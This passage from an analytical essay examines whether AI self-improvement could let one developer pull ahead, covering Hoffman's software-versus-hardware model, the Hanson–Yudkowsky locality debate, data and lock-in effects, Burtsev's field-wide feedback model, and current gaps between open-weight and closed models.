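A measure of capability can reach infinity while the system it measures improves only slightly. Suppose one version of an AI system fails once in 100 tasks, the next fails once in 1,000, and a third never fails. The average number of tasks between failures has gone to infinity, but the success rate has only risen from 99 to 100 percent. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

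Some tasks may leave little room for improvement on any measure. The economist Noah Smith collects arguments for this view on his blog Noahpinion. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, since a ball that is already nearly round cannot improve much. He thinks clever people are not quite at that point, but can get many of a computer's other advantages, such as perfect memory, by using tools.

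The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the world and which no amount of intelligence can remove. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning, and we score forecasts by their squared error. Someone who puts the chance at 60 percent has an average error of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster, who puts it at 70 percent, has an average error of 0.21.

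But the amount of irreducible error depends on what the forecaster can observe. Better polls might show that the same candidate was almost certain to win. In chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny measurement errors soon grow into large prediction errors. Better instruments help there too, but each further day of accurate forecasts requires much more precise measurements. In both cases, more intelligence without more data does little to reduce the error.

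Smith thinks people may already be near the limit in some kinds of thinking, but he gives three reasons why AI could still raise productivity enormously. Companies can build as many AI workers as they can afford. AI could record and combine the small tricks that skilled workers use but can't explain, such as those used at the German company Zeiss to make extremely smooth mirrors for chip-printing machines. It might also find what Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for people to grasp or explain.

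The first reason is the strongest, because it doesn't require more than human-level intelligence. The main evidence for cloud laws is that language models learned to write fluently after researchers had failed for decades to reduce language to simple rules. Nobody knows whether economies or turbulent air are like language in this way. If they are, some of the error that now looks irreducible is irreducible only for people.

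A limit on forecasting elections would not stop AI from improving AI, which depends on narrow capability, the skill that improves algorithms.

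## Who keeps the advantage: one project or the whole economy

AI research could speed itself up without putting any one developer further ahead, because all developers would accelerate together if every discovery spread within days. A small lead could grow if discoveries stayed inside the project that made them. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* analyzes an AI project's choice between improving itself and earning money to buy computers.

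### A project that can work or trade

In Hoffman's model, an AI's intelligence, I, depends on its software, S, and its hardware, H:

I = S^a × H^b.

The AI spends a share x of its effort on improving its software and the rest on paid work, which buys hardware:

dS/dt = g × x × I

dH/dt = h × (1 − x) × I

Here g is the software improvement from one unit of effort, and h is the hardware that one unit of effort can earn.

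The exponents are elasticities, so a unit of effort raises intelligence by the proportion a × g/S if it goes into software and b × h/H if it goes into paid work. A project that wants to grow as fast as possible should do whichever gives more. As it does so, that return falls, until the two are equal:

a × g/S = b × h/H.

To keep them equal, S and H must then grow by the same percentage, which means that g × x/S = h × (1 − x)/H. Dividing this equation by the one above gives x/a = (1 − x)/b, so the best split is

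x = a/(a + b).

The share of its effort that the project devotes to earning money for hardware doesn't depend on the price of hardware. If hardware is more expensive, the project ends up with less of it.

Once H is a fixed multiple of S, intelligence is proportional to S^(a+b), and so is the growth of S. The growth exponent p is therefore a + b, and growth is singular if a + b is greater than one.

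Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.4. Then the AI should spend two thirds of its effort on its own software and one third on paid work, and p is 1.2. If software and hardware take a year to double, the next doubling takes 0.87 years, and both become infinite in the model after 7.7 years. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, the best split is still two thirds to one third, but p is 0.9 and growth slows. The share of effort spent on self-improvement therefore does not show whether progress will accelerate.

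The condition on a + b also requires intelligence to be proportional to S^a × H^b. In Hoffman's opening example, intelligence is instead the logarithm of S × H, so growth is not singular even though a and b are both 1 and a + b is 2. The best split is one half.

Hoffman finds the same split when hardware gets cheaper or the AI's work earns more. This result is approximate, because a project has to buy some extra hardware to keep the two returns equal as prices fall. The correction is small if the project grows much faster than prices fall.

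Borrowing makes more difference. Investors' money can buy hardware but not secret software. In the worked case, once investors supply more than a third of the project's total resources, the AI should stop earning money and work only on improving itself. (Hoffman gives this threshold as a/(a + b), but it should be b/(a + b). The two are the same only if a and b are equal.) AI companies with generous investors may therefore be closer to pure self-improvement than a project that had to fund itself.

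### Secret software, hardware for sale

Suppose one project has twice the software and twice the hardware of its rival, with the exponents still at 0.8 and 0.4. If both keep their software secret, the leader is 2^1.2 ≈ 2.3 times as intelligent and adds 2.3 times as much of each input. Since it started with only twice as much of each, its relative lead grows.

If all projects share their software, the leader's only advantage is its twofold lead in hardware. This makes it 2^0.4 = 1.32 times as intelligent as its rival, so it adds only 1.32 times as much hardware and its lead falls below twofold. But p for the whole field is still 1.2 as long as somebody keeps improving the software, so the field still heads for singular growth. Hoffman thinks a single winner is unlikely if developers share or license their algorithms, since anyone could then assemble a leading AI whenever it was profitable.

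The other assumption, that hardware is for sale, affects whether growth accelerates at all. If nobody can get more chips, H stays fixed and p falls to a, which is 0.8 here.

Present practice fits neither assumption well. Leading companies keep their best algorithms and models to themselves, but some competitors publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers hiring talented people and distillation as ways for developers with few chips to keep up. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and it works without access to the better model's code.

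Developers can buy chips, but the supply is limited. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, although the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4. American export controls also restrict what Chinese developers can buy. Although followers benefit when software advances leak, the limited supply of chips favors whoever already has them or can outbid the others.

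### Copying against compounding

At the end of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson called locality, meaning whether gains stay in one place, "the real sticking point". He had said that the best competitor's lead grows if winning once helps it win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The lead shrinks if competitors can see what the others are doing, follow common standards, or buy from one another, because the winner's gains then also benefit its suppliers.

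Hanson saw a historical trend towards smaller leads. The form of life that won on the early Earth seems to have left no trace of any other, but farming and industry made many groups rich. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily. He also thought futurists overestimate self-sufficiency. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. To leave the rest behind, one AI project would need many deep insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough.

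Yudkowsky imagined a race between states that run simulated human researchers at 10,000 times human speed. One state finds a way to make its researchers think 50 percent faster, 50 minutes before the others do. For the researchers, 50 minutes is about a year, so the faster ones fit in an extra half-year of work, during which they might find further speed-ups. Yudkowsky used this scenario, which he did not expect to happen, to argue that races become less stable as technology takes over more of its own production, because a small lead can then grow large before anyone reacts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in 2025, in a passage quoted by Whitfill and Wu. He wrote that since AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

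Yudkowsky accepted that a 50 percent advantage would not compound much if each group got most of its research from outside. So he and Hanson disagree partly about a measurable quantity, the share of a project's progress that comes from other projects.

Yudkowsky expected this share to be small because AI systems with different designs could not easily exchange what they knew. Two systems that had each learned what an apple is would store the idea in incompatible forms. This argument is much weaker now that most leading systems use the Transformer design, they can exchange knowledge as text, and developers can distil one model into another. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI systems that did share their gains might advance together and leave humans behind, because people cannot upgrade their own brains.

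### Users, data and revenue

A lead can also grow because customers attract more customers. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose half of all users value technology A by 10 units more than B, and the other half value B by 10 units more than A. Each existing user adds one unit to a technology's value, and new users arrive in random order. At first, everyone chooses their favourite. Once one technology is more than 10 users ahead, every later user chooses it, including those who would have preferred the other. In this example, lock-in takes 121 users on average, and either technology can win. Arthur showed that chance can lock in the technology that would have been worse in the long run.

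AI users do not seem locked in to that extent, at least for routine work. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one software executive said use of open-weight models had surged because leading models were "too expensive". Another said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many everyday tasks.

Data could create a stronger loop. In *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (2019), Maryam Farboodi and colleagues model firms that collect data as a by-product of doing business. Larger firms collect more data, which makes them more productive, so they grow and collect still more. A small firm that uses data well can still overtake larger ones if it can finance its early losses.

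Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp argue in *A Model of the Data Economy* (2021) that this advantage eventually fades, because data improves predictions and prediction error can't fall below zero. Suppose a prediction's squared error is 100 divided by the number of records. Firms with 100 and 1,000 records have errors of 1 and 0.1. Once they have 10,000 and 100,000 records, their errors are 0.01 and 0.001, so the same tenfold lead in data hardly matters. The loop would last longer if data allowed AI to take on new tasks, as it might if AI systems learned on the job.

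Revenue can buy computing power, which is useful for almost any task. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If every company reinvests the same share of its revenue, a tenfold lead in chips widens only if ten times the chips bring in more than ten times the revenue. Cheap competitors make it harder for the leader to earn that much, and a follower can also buy chips with investors' money instead of its own revenue.

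### A field that feeds itself

The field as a whole may be able to sustain an acceleration even if no single developer's own feedback loop is strong enough to do so. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies the rule for linked research sectors to links between developers. Under this rule, progress amplifies itself if the dominant eigenvalue of the table of links exceeds one. Each entry in the table is the effect of one developer's gain on another's research, relative to how fast research gets harder for the recipient.

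Suppose there are three equal developers. Each unit of progress leads to another 0.7 units at the developer that made it and 0.2 units at each of the other two. Alone, each developer's loop has a strength of 0.7 and fades. Together, the strength is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. If one developer makes an extra gain of 10 percent, its effects in later rounds are roughly:

| Round | Leader's gain | Gain of each follower | Total | Leader's margin |
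|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 12.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 13.3 | 1.3 |

The total grows by 10 percent a round while the leader's margin halves. If the developers shared nothing and each had a loop of strength 1.1, the total in each round would be the same as here, but all of it would belong to the leader. With equal developers, the margin grows only if the strength of a developer's own loop, minus the spillover to each rival, exceeds one. Here that difference is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A field can therefore accelerate without the leader's margin widening.

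Burtsev also simulates three scenarios. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence across many tasks, halfway to the limit of current research methods, and superintelligence four fifths of the way there:

| Scenario | Research effort | Delay before gains return | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 |
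| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 |

The open ecosystem gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest, in 2.8 years, despite having the least research effort and a longer delay than the closed laboratories. None of its three developers could sustain an acceleration alone, but strong sharing between them makes up for this. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured how much discoveries at real laboratories speed up research elsewhere.

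Sharing might also reduce effort by much more than the fifth that Burtsev assumes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get through the takeoff period, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research shares. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace voluntarily, because none could get ahead. Openness slows the field in this model but speeds it up in Burtsev's because more of the laboratories' effort here depends on the hope of winning.

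### How large are leads now?

Leads among the most capable AI models have been short. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leading model has held it for about seven weeks. But laboratories release models at intervals, so two laboratories improving at the same pace could keep overtaking each other without either gaining on the other.

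How far followers trail the leader is a better guide. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. An earlier Epoch AI measurement put the lag at three months and 7 points. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models found that American developers have made every model at the top of the index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

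The lag differs on other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and suggests that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which could exaggerate the gap on private tests.

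A short lag can also go with a large gap in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index in June, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By June, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

Some leads may be shorter than the leading companies think. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reports, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks. However, general benchmarks may not reflect the cyber capabilities Amodei meant.

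### What a stronger loop could change

Many followers have far fewer chips than the leaders, so without copying we would expect them to fall further behind each year. Their lag has grown by only about a month, which suggests that they are learning a good deal from the leaders or using their chips better. A steady lag alone would not prove copying, because a follower with the leader's resources would stay a fixed time behind even if it copied nothing.

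The same lag would matter more if progress were faster. If software efficiency triples every year, a project with a four-month lead has software 1.4 times as efficient as its followers'. If efficiency doubled every month, the same lead would make it 16 times as efficient. As research sped up, followers would have to copy faster to keep the capability gap from widening.

A lead in AI also gives its holder better AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model 8 index points ahead does the research work of 3 to 11 copies of the weaker model. If running AI researchers accounts for a tenth of research effort, this advantage raises a laboratory's effort by only 13 to 27 percent. If it accounted for half, the advantage would multiply the laboratory's effort by 1.8 to 3.3.

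METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic implies a feedback strength below one. With feedback that weak, we wouldn't expect leads to snowball even if laboratories kept every discovery secret, so current leads can't settle the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. A better test would be whether followers fall further behind as AI takes over more of the research, after allowing for differences in chips.

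Followers can now pay to use a leader's released models, both for their own research and as a source of training data. If a laboratory kept its best model for internal research, followers would lose both uses and the laboratory's lead would grow. Public benchmarks might not show this growth, because they cover only models that outsiders can use, and the laboratory's measured lead would shrink.
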